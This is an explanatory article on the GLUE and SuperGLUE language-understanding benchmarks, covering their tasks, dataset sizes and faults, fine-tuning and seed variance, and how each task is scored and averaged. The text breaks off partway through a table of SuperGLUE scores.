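# GLUE and SuperGLUE: tasks, scoring, limits, and comparing models by the median of several seeded runs

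## What are GLUE and SuperGLUE, and how is a model tested on them?

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a collection of nine English-language tasks for testing language models. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released it in 2018. SuperGLUE, released in 2019, is a harder collection of eight tasks with the same design. In each task, the model answers a question about short texts, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, and its answers are checked against known ones. The model gets a score on every task, and people rank models by the mean of those scores.

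A model's score depends partly on chance. Before the test, a researcher trains the model further on each task, and this training involves random choices. Different choices give the same model different scores, which can vary by several points on the smallest tasks. Some researchers therefore train a model several times and report the median, or middle, score. It is hard to tell whether two models with nearly equal medians are equally good, and doing so requires some knowledge of how the scores are produced.

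### Why a collection of tasks

In 2018 most systems for understanding language did one job. A program that sorted film reviews into good and bad, for example, could not detect paraphrases. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, observed that such systems also struggled with text unlike their training data. The researchers wanted a test that would favour models whose knowledge of English carries over from one task to another.

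Wang and colleagues designed GLUE to favour models that can use knowledge from elsewhere, mainly by including tasks with very different amounts of training data. The largest task, MNLI, has 393,000 labelled examples, while RTE has 2,500 and WNLI has only 634. A model trained from scratch can learn very little from 634 examples, so it needs other knowledge to do well on the small tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore expected that a set of unrelated single-task models would eventually be uncompetitive. They assembled GLUE from existing datasets that the field already considered difficult, and they allowed any kind of model that can take in a sentence or a pair of sentences and give an answer.

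Their own first results supported the idea only modestly. The best model trained jointly on all the tasks averaged 70.0, against 66.5 for the best set of separately trained models. The large gains came from a different way of sharing knowledge, using pretrained models, which are networks that train on a large body of text before they see any benchmark task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained a network at Google on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and training it to predict them. BERT is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The larger version, BERT-large, averaged 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for OpenAI's earlier GPT model. The data-poor tasks also separated the models, much as GLUE's designers had hoped. On RTE, BERT-large answered 70.1% of the test questions correctly,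 against 56.0% for GPT.

By July 2019, the best GLUE average was above the estimated score of non-expert people, which left little room for telling better models from worse ones. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and publicly called for new ones, receiving about 30 proposals. They discarded those with unsuitable licences or formats and tested the rest on a BERT-based model and on people. They then dropped tasks that were too easy for the model or that people could not do without extensive training. Several of SuperGLUE's eight tasks require a model to read a whole paragraph, and three have fewer than 600 training examples.

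### One model on one task

In each RTE example, a model such as BERT-large is given two texts and has to decide whether the first entails the second, meaning that a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. One example pairs a news sentence about the death of Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, with the statement that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The right answer is "not entailed" because, although he did have an accident, nothing in the news sentence lets a reader conclude that.

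The examples are split into three sets. The model learns from the training set, which has about 2,500 examples with answers. The researcher keeps the development set, another 277 examples with answers, out of training and uses it to check how well the training went. The test set has about 3,000 examples, and the organisers don't release its answers.

A pretrained BERT cannot give a yes-or-no answer, so the researcher adds an output layer, a small set of new weights that turns the model's vectors into an answer. The software joins the two texts into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between them. BERT produces a vector for every position, and the one at the front marker, which has 1,024 numbers, represents the whole pair. The output layer uses 1,024 weights for each of the two possible answers to compute two numbers from this vector, a for "entailed" and b for "not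 entailed". The softmax function converts these into probabilities. The probability of "entailed" is e^a / (e^a + e^b), so a = 1.2 and b = 0.2 give 73%.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports that this layer's 2,048 weights make up 0.0006% of the model's 340 million. They are also the only weights that start out random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, so the model's answers are guesses until these weights are trained.

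The next step is fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model further on the labelled examples of one task. The software takes a handful of training examples, called a batch, and computes a loss for each, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if "entailed" is correct and 1.31 if it is not. The software then shifts all 340 million weights, old and new, a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of these shifts. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

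Dodge and colleagues used batches of 16, a learning rate of 0.00002 and three epochs. For RTE, this means about 156 updates per epoch and fewer than 500 in total, after one million updates in pretraining. The model gains nearly all of its ability with English during pretraining.

Researchers use the development set to choose the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs. Devlin and colleagues fixed the batch size at 32 and the number of epochs at three, tried four learning rates on each task, and kept the one with the highest development score. One complete fine-tuning of one model on one task is a run, so this takes at least four runs per task. Runs take little computing time. Devlin and colleagues reported that their results could be reproduced from the pretrained model in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU (a unit of Google's AI hardware), whereas pretraining BERT-large took four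 days on 16 of them.

Finally, the chosen model answers the test questions, and the researcher uploads the answers to the GLUE website, which compares them with the hidden labels and returns a score. For the next task, the researcher goes back to the original pretrained weights, adds a new output layer and starts again. A GLUE average of this sort therefore combines the scores of separately fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues tested BERT in the same way, fine-tuning one copy per task for up to ten epochs.

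### What the seed decides

A computer generates random numbers from a starting number, the random seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. In fine-tuning, the seed fixes

- the initial weights of the output layer;
- the order of the training examples, and so which examples share a batch;
- dropout, a technique in which the software switches off a random selection of values inside the network at each update (one in ten, for BERT) so that the network does not come to depend on any few of them.

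The pretrained weights, the examples and the settings stay the same from seed to seed. When two runs differ only in their seed, there is no reason to treat one score rather than the other as the model's real score. The spread of scores across many such runs is the seed variance. Researchers generally use one seed for all the randomness in a run, though Dodge and colleagues used one seed for the output layer's initial weights and another for the data order to separate their effects.

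In the original BERT experiments, Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted it several times with different seeds. Each restart used a new data order and new output-layer weights, and they kept the run that did best on the development set. The 70.1 on RTE is the test score of a run they selected this way.

### Why most published scores are development scores

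A test score is the cleaner measurement, because only the organisers can see the test labels, so developers can't tune a model to them. Both suites also limit submissions, to stop teams from submitting repeatedly and keeping whatever raises the score. GLUE accepts two submissions a day from each user, while SuperGLUE accepts two a day and at most six a month. SuperGLUE's rules let developers use almost any public or private data, but forbid them to build a system using the unlabelled test texts or to let it share information between test examples.

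These limits make it impractical to study seeds on the test set. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on RTE 625 times. Scoring every run on the test server would have taken 313 days at GLUE's rate and more than eight years at SuperGLUE's. Researchers comparing many models or runs therefore use the development set, where they can score runs immediately and without limit. *On Losses for Modern Language Models* (2020), a comparison of pretraining methods, cites the private test set and the large number of experiments as its reasons for using development scores. It submitted only the final models to the test server.

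The researcher now uses the development set twice, first to pick the best run and then to grade it. That run ranks first partly because of luck with those particular examples, so its score tends to overstate how the model would do on new ones, and the tendency grows with the number of runs. The early GLUE results mostly avoided this problem. Wang and colleagues trained each of their models three times and took the test score of the run with the best development score, and Devlin and colleagues made a single submission for each size of BERT.

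### Who uses the two suites in 2026

Developers of encoders and other small models are the main users of GLUE and SuperGLUE. Encoders take little compute to run over large volumes of text, and *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists document retrieval and the filtering of training data among their current uses. The larger of the paper's two models, with 380 million parameters (adjustable weights), averages 91.0 on eight GLUE development sets, compared with 90.8 for its closest rival of similar size.

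With margins that thin, the details of the procedure matter, and they have grown more elaborate since BERT. On each of the four small tasks, Park and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings with four seeds, or 216 runs per task for one model. They took the best score for each seed and reported the median of the four. Other papers, such as *ModernELECTRA* (2026), still use one seed. That paper, which covers encoders of 35 million parameters or fewer, reports the best development score from a search over settings. Its 31-million-parameter model averages 86.0, compared with 83.5 for a competitor under the same protocol, and leads by 8.0 points on RTE. With only one seed per model, we can't tell how much of that lead would remain with a different seed.

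Researchers also test small text-generating models on these tasks. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) used all nine GLUE tasks to compare training methods on a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a study of pretraining, placed SuperGLUE midway between tests of plain word prediction and multiple-choice questions.

Researchers mostly test general-purpose chat models on other benchmarks. These models are decoders, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and they can answer a question in a prompt without fine-tuning on the task. In *Seq vs Seq* (2025), researchers built matched pairs of encoders and decoders, then tested the encoders on GLUE and the decoders on question sets such as ARC, a collection of school science questions. To compare an encoder with a decoder, Park and colleagues used six multiple-choice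 benchmarks instead of GLUE, which they describe as the most widely used for decoders. The six include MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that is also one of the eight SuperGLUE tasks.

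## What do the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks ask of a model?

Eight of the nine GLUE tasks are classification tasks, in which the model assigns one of two or three labels to one or two short texts. In the ninth, STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are on a numerical scale. In SuperGLUE's tasks the model also chooses an answer, but some of the texts are whole paragraphs or news articles, and in one task the model picks a name from a news article.

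### The nine GLUE tasks

The sizes in this table are those of the GLUE files on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets.

| Task | Question | Source of the texts | Training | Development | Test | Example and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | Books and articles on linguistics | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 | "Our friends won't buy this analysis, let alone the next one we propose." Yes |
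| SST-2 | Is the opinion positive or negative? | Film reviews | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | "hide new secretions from the parental units" Negative |
| MRPC | Do the two sentences mean the same? | Online news | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | Two wordings of a report that a man accused his brother of distorting his evidence. Yes |
| QQP | Do the two questions mean the same? | Quora, a question-and-answer site | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 | A question about life as a maths student, and one about preparing for a language exam. No |
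| STS-B | How similar are the two sentences, from 0 to 5? | Headlines, captions, entailment data | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | "A plane is taking off." and "An air plane is taking off." 5 |
| MNLI | Does the first text entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | Ten kinds of text, including speech, fiction and government reports | 392,702 | 9,815 + 9,832 | 9,796 + 9,847 | "Cream skimming" has two dimensions, product and geography; these two are what make it work. Neither |
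| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | Wikipedia | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 | "When did the third Digimon series begin?" and a sentence about how dark the series is. No |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | News and Wikipedia | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." and "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." No |
| WNLI | Does the text entail a sentence in which a noun replaces its pronoun? | Hand-written puzzles; fiction for the test set | 635 | 71 | 146 | A pin goes through a carrot, and "when I pulled the pin out, it had a hole"; "The carrot had a hole." Yes |

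CoLA and SST-2 are the only tasks with a single text. CoLA's sentences come from linguists' writing, where judgements about whether a sentence is grammatical are the main evidence for theories of syntax. The text in SST-2 can be a sentence fragment, as the example shows.

MRPC and QQP both test whether a model can recognize paraphrases, but 68% of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, compared with 37% in QQP. A model that answered "yes" to every MRPC pair would be right about two-thirds of the time, so GLUE scores both tasks on a second measure besides accuracy.

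MNLI has two development sets and two test sets. The "matched" sets contain the same kinds of text as the training set, while the "mismatched" sets contain other kinds to test whether the model can apply what it learned to unfamiliar writing.

Some of these sizes differ from those in the GLUE paper. Wang and colleagues list 7,000 training examples for STS-B, which is close to the combined size of the training and development sets (7,249), and 634 for WNLI, one fewer than the file contains. They also give the STS-B scale as 1 to 5, as does the description on Hugging Face. The original annotators used a scale of 0 to 5, which is the range given in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The error in the scale doesn't affect results, because models train on the numbers in the file.

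GLUE's website withholds the test labels for all nine tasks, but some of those labels were already public in some form. Wang and colleagues obtained unpublished labels from the creators of CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI. For the other five tasks, including RTE, the secrecy of the labels depends partly on developers not looking for them elsewhere.

### RTE

RTE stands for Recognizing Textual Entailment, the name of a series of annual competitions. Wang and colleagues merged the data from the first, second, third and fifth. They left out the fourth because it isn't publicly available, and the sixth and seventh because those had a different format.

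Some of the competitions used the same three labels as MNLI (entailment, contradiction and neutral). Wang and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into "not entailed". Under the three-label scheme, the pair about weapons in Iraq would be a contradiction, since the two headlines can't both be true. The earlier example about Christopher Reeve would be neutral, since the news sentence neither supports the claim that he had an accident nor rules it out. RTE labels both pairs "not entailed", so an RTE score can't show whether a model distinguishes a false statement from an unsupported one.

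A program that labeled a pair "entailed" whenever the words overlapped would get the Iraq pair wrong. The first headline contains every word of the second, in the same order, but the word "No" reverses the meaning.

The label depends on whether the first text supports the second, regardless of whether the second is true. *Attention Flows* (2020), a study of how to visualise models' inner workings, gives an RTE pair in which the first text places Mount Olympus at the centre of the earth and the second repeats the claim. It lists the answer as "entailed", although the mountain is in Greece. In the example of Reeve's accident, the second text is true but not entailed. A model that has learned many facts in pretraining must therefore avoid answering whether the second text is true.

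The two answers in RTE are almost equally common. Wang and colleagues report a majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most frequent answer, of 50.3% on the test set and 52.7% (146 of 277 examples) on the development set. A model that scores 60% has therefore learned only a little about the task.

RTE and MNLI are nearly the same task, but MNLI has about 158 times as many training examples, so developers can train a model on MNLI first to improve its RTE score. When Wang and colleagues did this with BERT-large, its RTE test score rose from 71.6 to 79.0. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues at Microsoft (2019) found a larger gain from training one BERT-based model on all the GLUE tasks together. It scored 83.4 on the RTE development set, against 72.0 for the same design trained on RTE alone. The gain on MNLI, which already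 had plenty of data, was only half a point. Two RTE scores are therefore hard to compare unless both models had access to the same labelled data from other tasks.

RTE is also one of the two GLUE tasks that the organisers carried over into SuperGLUE, with the same data and format. The best score had risen from about 56% when GLUE appeared to 86.3% by mid-2019, but it was still about seven points below the estimated human score. The SuperGLUE paper lists only 300 test examples, but this is evidently a misprint for 3,000, since TensorFlow lists 3,000 for the SuperGLUE version, the same as for GLUE.

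### Two converted tasks and their faults

QNLI and WNLI began as other kinds of task. Wang and colleagues converted them into yes-or-no questions about pairs of texts so that a model could handle them like RTE, but each conversion left a fault in the data.

QNLI comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Annotators wrote questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a model has to find the words in the paragraph that answer each question. For QNLI, Wang and colleagues paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph, then removed pairs with few words in common. The model has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. This is easier than SQuAD because the model does not have to find the exact words, but harder in that the text it is given may not contain the answer.

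They also wanted to keep models from relying on shared vocabulary, so they measured how similar each sentence was to the question by comparing the averages of their word vectors. They kept all the cases in which the most similar sentence was not the answer, and added an equal number in which it was the answer but another sentence was a close second.

The fault was that the pairs were not independent. The same question could appear twice, once with the right sentence and once with a wrong one, and a model could score higher by comparing the two. Suppose it gives the right sentence a 70% probability of containing the answer and the wrong one 60%. If it classifies each pair separately, it answers "yes" to both and gets one wrong. If it answers "yes" only for the higher probability, it gets both right. Picking the better of two sentences is an easier problem than the one Wang and colleagues intended.

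Liu and colleagues presented this comparison as a better way to set up the task. They trained their model to score the right sentence above its competitors, and it reached 96.1 on the first version of the QNLI development set, compared with 90.5 for ordinary BERT-large. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, and their scores on MNLI, QQP, MRPC and RTE were less than a point apart. Nearly all of the 5.6-point gain on QNLI therefore probably came from the comparison.

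GLUE's organisers then released a second version of QNLI, the one in the table above. The first version had about 108,000 training examples. The version of Liu and colleagues' model trained on all the tasks together scored 97.4 on the old development set but 92.9 on the new one, where it beat BERT-large by only half a point.

The practice continued after the new version. *FreeLB* (2019), which introduced a training method that slightly changes the model's input vectors, still describes "tricks" for getting high scores on QNLI and WNLI. For QNLI, *FreeLB* looked for test pairs with the same question and answered "entailment" for whichever sentence scored higher. SuperGLUE's rule against sharing information between test examples would forbid this. A QNLI score obtained this way isn't comparable with one from a model that judges each pair on its own.

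WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns. In the carrot example, "it" could grammatically refer to either the pin or the carrot, so a reader has to know that pushing a pin through a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot. Wang and colleagues made two sentence pairs from such a puzzle by replacing the pronoun with each candidate, giving "The carrot had a hole", which follows from the text, and "The pin had a hole", which does not.

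Wang and colleagues explain in the SuperGLUE paper that a text from the training set often appears again in the development set with the other candidate and the opposite label. (The Hugging Face description says the second sentences are shared, not the first, but the consequence is the same.) Suppose the training set contains the carrot version, labelled "entailed", and the development set contains the pin version. A model that has memorised the text about the pin and carrot with the answer "entailed" will give the wrong answer for the pin.

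The training set has only 635 examples, so a large model can easily memorise it and may then score far below chance on the development set. Researchers use the development set to choose their settings, so a search for the highest score will tend to favour runs that have learned little from the training data.

The test set is unbalanced. Its 146 examples come from fiction, and 65% of them have the answer "not entailed", while the training set is evenly balanced. A model that always gives this answer therefore scores 65.1%. In February 2019, Liu and colleagues noted that no system submitted to GLUE had done better, and that many developers submitted the most frequent answer for every example. Wang and colleagues had done the same for their own models.

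By mid-2019, the best WNLI score had jumped to 90.4% because researchers had used simple rules to generate large amounts of extra training data. Developers also stopped using the converted format. *FreeLB*, for example, used another group's training data in the original Winograd form, along with a copy of the test set in which that group had marked the relevant words. Its WNLI result therefore doesn't show how well a model can learn from GLUE's own 635 pairs.

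Many papers leave out WNLI. *ConvBERT* (2020), which introduced a more efficient variant of BERT, mentions the problems with the task's construction that GLUE's website acknowledges. *Training ELECTRA Augmented with Multi-word Selection* (2021) excludes the task because of these problems and cites two earlier papers that did the same. Many published GLUE averages, including those for UltraBERT, therefore cover eight tasks.

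### How the organisers chose the SuperGLUE tasks

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but the best models could not. They ruled out tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as those using medical notes. A program had to score the answers much as a human would, which excluded some tasks where the model writes free text. They also required existing public training data.

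QuAC, a dataset of conversational questions, was among the roughly 30 proposals. It was rejected because its format differed so much from the others that developers might have spent their time designing special models for it. Many medical datasets were available only with their owners' explicit permission.

Other proposals failed because BERT was already too good at them:

- On PAWS, in which the model has to recognise paraphrases among sentences with rearranged words, BERT got 91.9% right and people got 84%.
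- On a task about spotting insincere questions on Quora, BERT scored 67.2 and people 66.7.
- In judging whether a search query is well formed, people led by 88.4% to 82.3%, but the organisers considered the gap too small.

These comparisons depend on how well the people did, and the human scores came from crowd workers with brief training. Wang and colleagues call those scores conservative and note that they depend on clear instructions and the workers' effort. People who understood the PAWS task better might well have beaten BERT, and the task could then have remained a candidate.

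The procedure also made the choice of SuperGLUE tasks depend on one model, BERT, which was clearly worse than people at them in the first half of 2019. This made SuperGLUE a useful target for the next generation of models, but its tasks are not a representative sample of everything that understanding English involves.

### The eight SuperGLUE tasks

The sizes here come from TensorFlow's catalogue. For MultiRC, they count candidate answers, since the model judges each one separately.

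| Task | Question | Source of the texts | Training | Development | Test | Example and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | What is the answer, yes or no, given the passage? | Google searches and Wikipedia | 9,427 | 3,270 | 3,245 | A passage about Barq's root beer; "is barq's root beer a pepsi product" No |
| CB | Does the text commit its speaker to the statement, to its opposite, or to neither? | *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction, conversations | 250 | 56 | 250 | "do you think we are, setting a trend?" and the statement "they are setting a trend" Neither |
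| COPA | Which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect? | Hand-written, on topics from blogs and a photography encyclopedia | 400 | 100 | 500 | "My body cast a shadow over the grass." Cause: the sun was rising, or someone cut the grass? The sun |
| MultiRC | Is this candidate answer to a question about the paragraph right? | Seven kinds of text, including news, fiction and history | 27,243 | 4,848 | 9,693 | A story in which a sick friend turns up at a party after all; "Did Susan's sick friend recover?" with the candidate "Yes, she recovered" Right |
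| ReCoRD | Which name from the article fills the gap in the statement? | CNN and *Daily Mail* | 100,730 | 10,000 | 10,000 | An article about Puerto Rico's vote for statehood, with "US" and "Puerto Rico" among the names to choose from |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | News and Wikipedia | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | As in GLUE |
| WiC | Does the word have the same sense in both texts? | WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary | 5,428 | 638 | 1,400 | "Room and board." and "He nailed boards across the windows." No |
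| WSC | Does the marked pronoun refer to the marked noun? | Hand-written puzzles; fiction for the test set | 554 | 104 | 146 | Mark lies about himself to Pete, who uses it in a book; "He should have been more truthful." Is "he" Pete? No |

People typed BoolQ's questions into Google without knowing they would be used in a test. Annotators later matched each question with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. To answer the example, the model has to read that the Coca-Cola Company bottles Barq's and infer that Barq's is not a Pepsi product.

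CB, the CommitmentBank, is a narrower entailment task than RTE. Each text includes a sentence with a clause embedded in it, such as "we are setting a trend" in "do you think we are setting a trend?". Annotators judged how committed the speaker seems to the clause being true. Asking whether something is true does not commit the speaker either way, so the answer in this example is "neither". Wang and colleagues kept only the examples on which annotators mostly agreed, which left 250 for training and 56 for development, the smallest training and development sets in either suite.

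MultiRC questions can have several right answers. The question about Susan's friend has five candidates, three of them right, and the model has to judge each one independently. In the story, the friend is too sick to come, but later all five friends come, so the model has to combine sentences from different parts of the paragraph to infer that she recovered. The questions were written to require this.

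For MultiRC, the SuperGLUE paper lists 5,100 training answers to 456 questions, while TensorFlow and Hugging Face both list 27,243 answers. These figures are consistent if the 5,100 are questions and the 456 are paragraphs, which would mean about eleven questions per paragraph and five answers per question. The paper also loosely rounds WiC's 5,428 training examples up to 6,000.

The labels for WiC come from dictionaries and similar databases, which list each word's senses with example sentences. A system with access to those databases could look up many of the answers. SuperGLUE's rules therefore forbid developers from using the sense-labelled sentences from WordNet.

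WSC uses the same kind of puzzle as WNLI, without the conversion to entailment. Each example marks a pronoun and a noun phrase in a text, and the model decides whether the pronoun refers to the noun phrase. Wang and colleagues made sure no sentence appeared in more than one set, which removed the fault in WNLI's development set. But the development and test sets still differ. According to TensorFlow, the development set consists of true Winograd puzzles, in which changing one word can change what the pronoun refers to. The test examples come from fiction and are less ambiguous, but have more noun phrases to choose from. A good development score may therefore be a poor guide to the test score.

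Because the formats vary, the simple output layer that works for RTE is not enough for all of SuperGLUE. For COPA, Wang and colleagues gave BERT the premise with each alternative in turn. The output layer produced one number for each input, and they took the alternative with the higher number as the answer. They treated ReCoRD in much the same way, with one input for every name in the article. The output layer also received the vectors of the word in question for WiC, and those of the pronoun and the noun phrase for WSC. A SuperGLUE score therefore depends on a few more design decisions than a GLUE score does.

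### The diagnostic sets

Both suites also include diagnostic sets, which have no training examples and do not count towards the benchmark average. They are meant to show which features of language a model handles poorly.

Wang and colleagues wrote GLUE's diagnostic set by hand. They began with a list of features, such as double negation, and looked for sentences they could easily adapt to show each one. They edited each sentence to produce a pair with nearly the same words. They took 100 pairs each from news articles, the discussion site Reddit, Wikipedia and research papers on language technology, and invented another 150. Each of the 550 pairs provides two examples, because the model must judge whether each sentence entails the other. That makes 1,100 examples, although the file on Hugging Face has 1,104.

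One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence entails the first, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still. The first does not entail the second, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds only in flight. The sentences differ by two words, so a model that relies on shared vocabulary is likely to give the same answer in both directions and get one wrong.

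Each example has one or more of 33 tags, grouped into word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and world knowledge. The hummingbird pair, for instance, has tags for quantifiers and double negation. Researchers can use the tags to score a model separately on each feature.

The diagnostic set uses MNLI's three labels, and a model trained on MNLI answers it without further training. Some entailment datasets have a known weakness: models can guess the labels from the second sentence alone. To check the diagnostic set for this, Wang and colleagues trained one simple classifier on only the second sentences of MNLI and another on only those of SNLI, an older entailment dataset. The classifiers got 36.4% and 32.7% of the diagnostic set right, about what random guessing would give.

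Because Wang and colleagues chose the examples to show particular features, the set does not reflect how often those features occur in ordinary English. They advised against taking the raw scores too seriously and recommended the set for analysing errors and comparing models in more detail.

SuperGLUE reuses these examples but does not include MNLI as a task, so the model trained for RTE provides the answers. SuperGLUE also merges "contradiction" and "neutral" to match RTE's two labels. Unless the developer adds other data, the model learns about entailment only from RTE's training set, which is much smaller than MNLI's. A low score may therefore partly reflect a lack of training, which makes it harder to compare diagnostic results between the two suites.

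The second diagnostic set in SuperGLUE, Winogender, tests for gender bias. Each example has a sentence with "he" or "she" and a second sentence that states whom the pronoun refers to. An invented example is "The surgeon called the patient because she had the results", followed by "The surgeon had the results". Its twin would change only "she" to "he". The right answer is the same for both, so if a model's answer changes, the pronoun's gender caused the change. Hugging Face's dataset card for SuperGLUE lists 356 examples, or 178 pairs.

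Wang and colleagues report accuracy on Winogender and a gender parity score, which is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both examples. They warn that a low parity score is clear evidence of bias, but a high one does not show that a model is unbiased. The set covers only one kind of sentence and omits the gender-neutral "they". A model can also get a perfect parity score by giving the same answer to every example, so the score means little unless accuracy is also high.

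## How is each task scored, and how do the scores become one number?

GLUE and SuperGLUE scores all go up to 100, but they don't all measure the same thing. On RTE, a 60 means the model got 60% of the answers right, which is not much better than guessing. On CoLA, BERT-large's 60.5 is a correlation multiplied by 100, and it was 15 points higher than GPT's score. Each task has one or two measures, usually chosen to match earlier work on the dataset, and the benchmark average combines them all.

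### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. It is the only metric for five tasks in each suite: SST-2, MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI in GLUE, and BoolQ, COPA, RTE, WiC and WSC in SuperGLUE. Accuracy works well when the possible answers are about equally common, because a model then can't score well by always giving the same answer.

The answers in MRPC and QQP are unbalanced, so Wang and colleagues added a second measure, F1. It treats one answer as "positive", in this case "paraphrase". True positives (TP) are the paraphrases that the model recognises, false positives (FP) are other pairs that it wrongly calls paraphrases, and false negatives (FN) are paraphrases that it misses. Precision is the share of the model's "paraphrase" answers that are right, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of the real paraphrases that it finds, TP / (TP + FN).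 F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model needs both good precision and good recall.

A model that has learned nothing about paraphrases can score about 75 on MRPC by answering "paraphrase" to every pair. Since 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, for every 100 pairs it has 68 true positives, 32 false positives and no false negatives. Its accuracy is 68%, its precision is 0.68 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 136/168, or 81 on the 100-point scale. The MRPC score is the mean of accuracy and F1, about 75, which is the majority baseline that Dodge and colleagues list for the task.

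F1 gives this model a higher score than accuracy does, because F1 ignores true negatives and the positive answer is the more common one. A model that always gives the most common answer gets a low F1 only if that answer is the negative one. In QQP, for example, 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases, so a model that always says "no" has an accuracy of 63% but an F1 of zero.

Wang and colleagues did not score unbalanced tasks consistently. In BoolQ, always giving the most frequent answer is right 62.3% of the time, but they kept accuracy as the only measure because the dataset's creators had used it.

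### Matthews correlation for CoLA

CoLA has more grammatical sentences than ungrammatical ones. Its measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), uses all four counts, including true negatives (TN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing gives 0. For example, suppose a model judges 100 sentences, of which 70 are grammatical. It accepts 65 of the grammatical sentences and rejects 5, and it accepts 15 of the 30 ungrammatical ones and rejects 15. Its accuracy is 80%, and its MCC is (65 × 15 − 15 × 5) / √(80 × 70 × 30 × 20) = 900 / 1,833, or 0.49, which GLUE reports as 49. A model that calls every sentence grammatical would have an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 82, but an MCC of 0.

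MCC is also sensitive to errors on the rarer answer. If the model in this example correctly labels five more ungrammatical sentences, its accuracy rises from 80 to 85, while its MCC rises from 49 to 63. A gain of several points on CoLA can therefore require fewer changed answers than the same gain on a task with balanced answers and a similar number of examples.

### Correlations for STS-B

In STS-B, the model gives each pair of sentences a similarity rating, and two correlations compare its ratings with those of people. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line. If x is a person's rating, y is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are the means, then

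r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the ratings, so it depends only on their order. Suppose people rate four pairs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model rates them 0, 1, 2 and 5. The order is the same, so Spearman is 1, but Pearson is 0.96 because the last rating is too far from the others. If the model gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead, both correlations are 1, even though every rating is a point too high. A high STS-B score therefore shows that the model orders the pairs by similarity much as people do, but its ratings can still be too high or too low.

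### The SuperGLUE measures

CB has three possible answers, and "neither" is rarer than the other two. Wang and colleagues therefore combined accuracy with macro-averaged F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for the three answers. A model that always gives the most frequent answer is right on 48.4% of the test set. Its F1 is 65 for that answer and 0 for the other two, so its macro-averaged F1 is only 21.7.

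MultiRC also has two measures. One is F1 over all the candidate answers in the dataset, with "right" as the positive label. The other is exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model labels every candidate correctly. Exact match is much stricter, since a model that labels 80% of candidates correctly, with independent errors, will get a question with five candidates entirely right only 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). BERT-large scored 70.0 on F1 and 24.0 on exact match. A baseline that gives every candidate the same label scored 61.1 and 0.3, so BERT's lead was about 9 points on F1 and 24 on exact match.

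In ReCoRD, the model picks a name from a news article, and the same person or place may appear there under several names. Token F1 is twice the number of words the chosen name shares with a right answer, divided by the total number of words in both. If the right answer is "Ricardo Rossello" and the model picks "Rossello", the token F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67, and the exact match is 0. When an example has several acceptable names, the model gets its best score over all of them, so "Rossello" would get full marks if it were also on the list. In practice, the two measures give similar results. BERT-large, for example, scored 72.0 on token F1 and 71.3 on exact match.

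### The average

Wang and colleagues calculate the GLUE score by taking the mean of the measures within each task, then the mean of those task scores. SuperGLUE uses the same procedure. This table applies it to the SuperGLUE test scores of BERT-large and of a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. Where a task has two measures, the number after the equals sign is the task score.

| Task | Measures | Most frequent answer | BERT-large |
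|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Accuracy | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| CB | Macro F1, accuracy | 21.7, 48.4 = 35.1 | 75.7, 83.6 = 79.7 |
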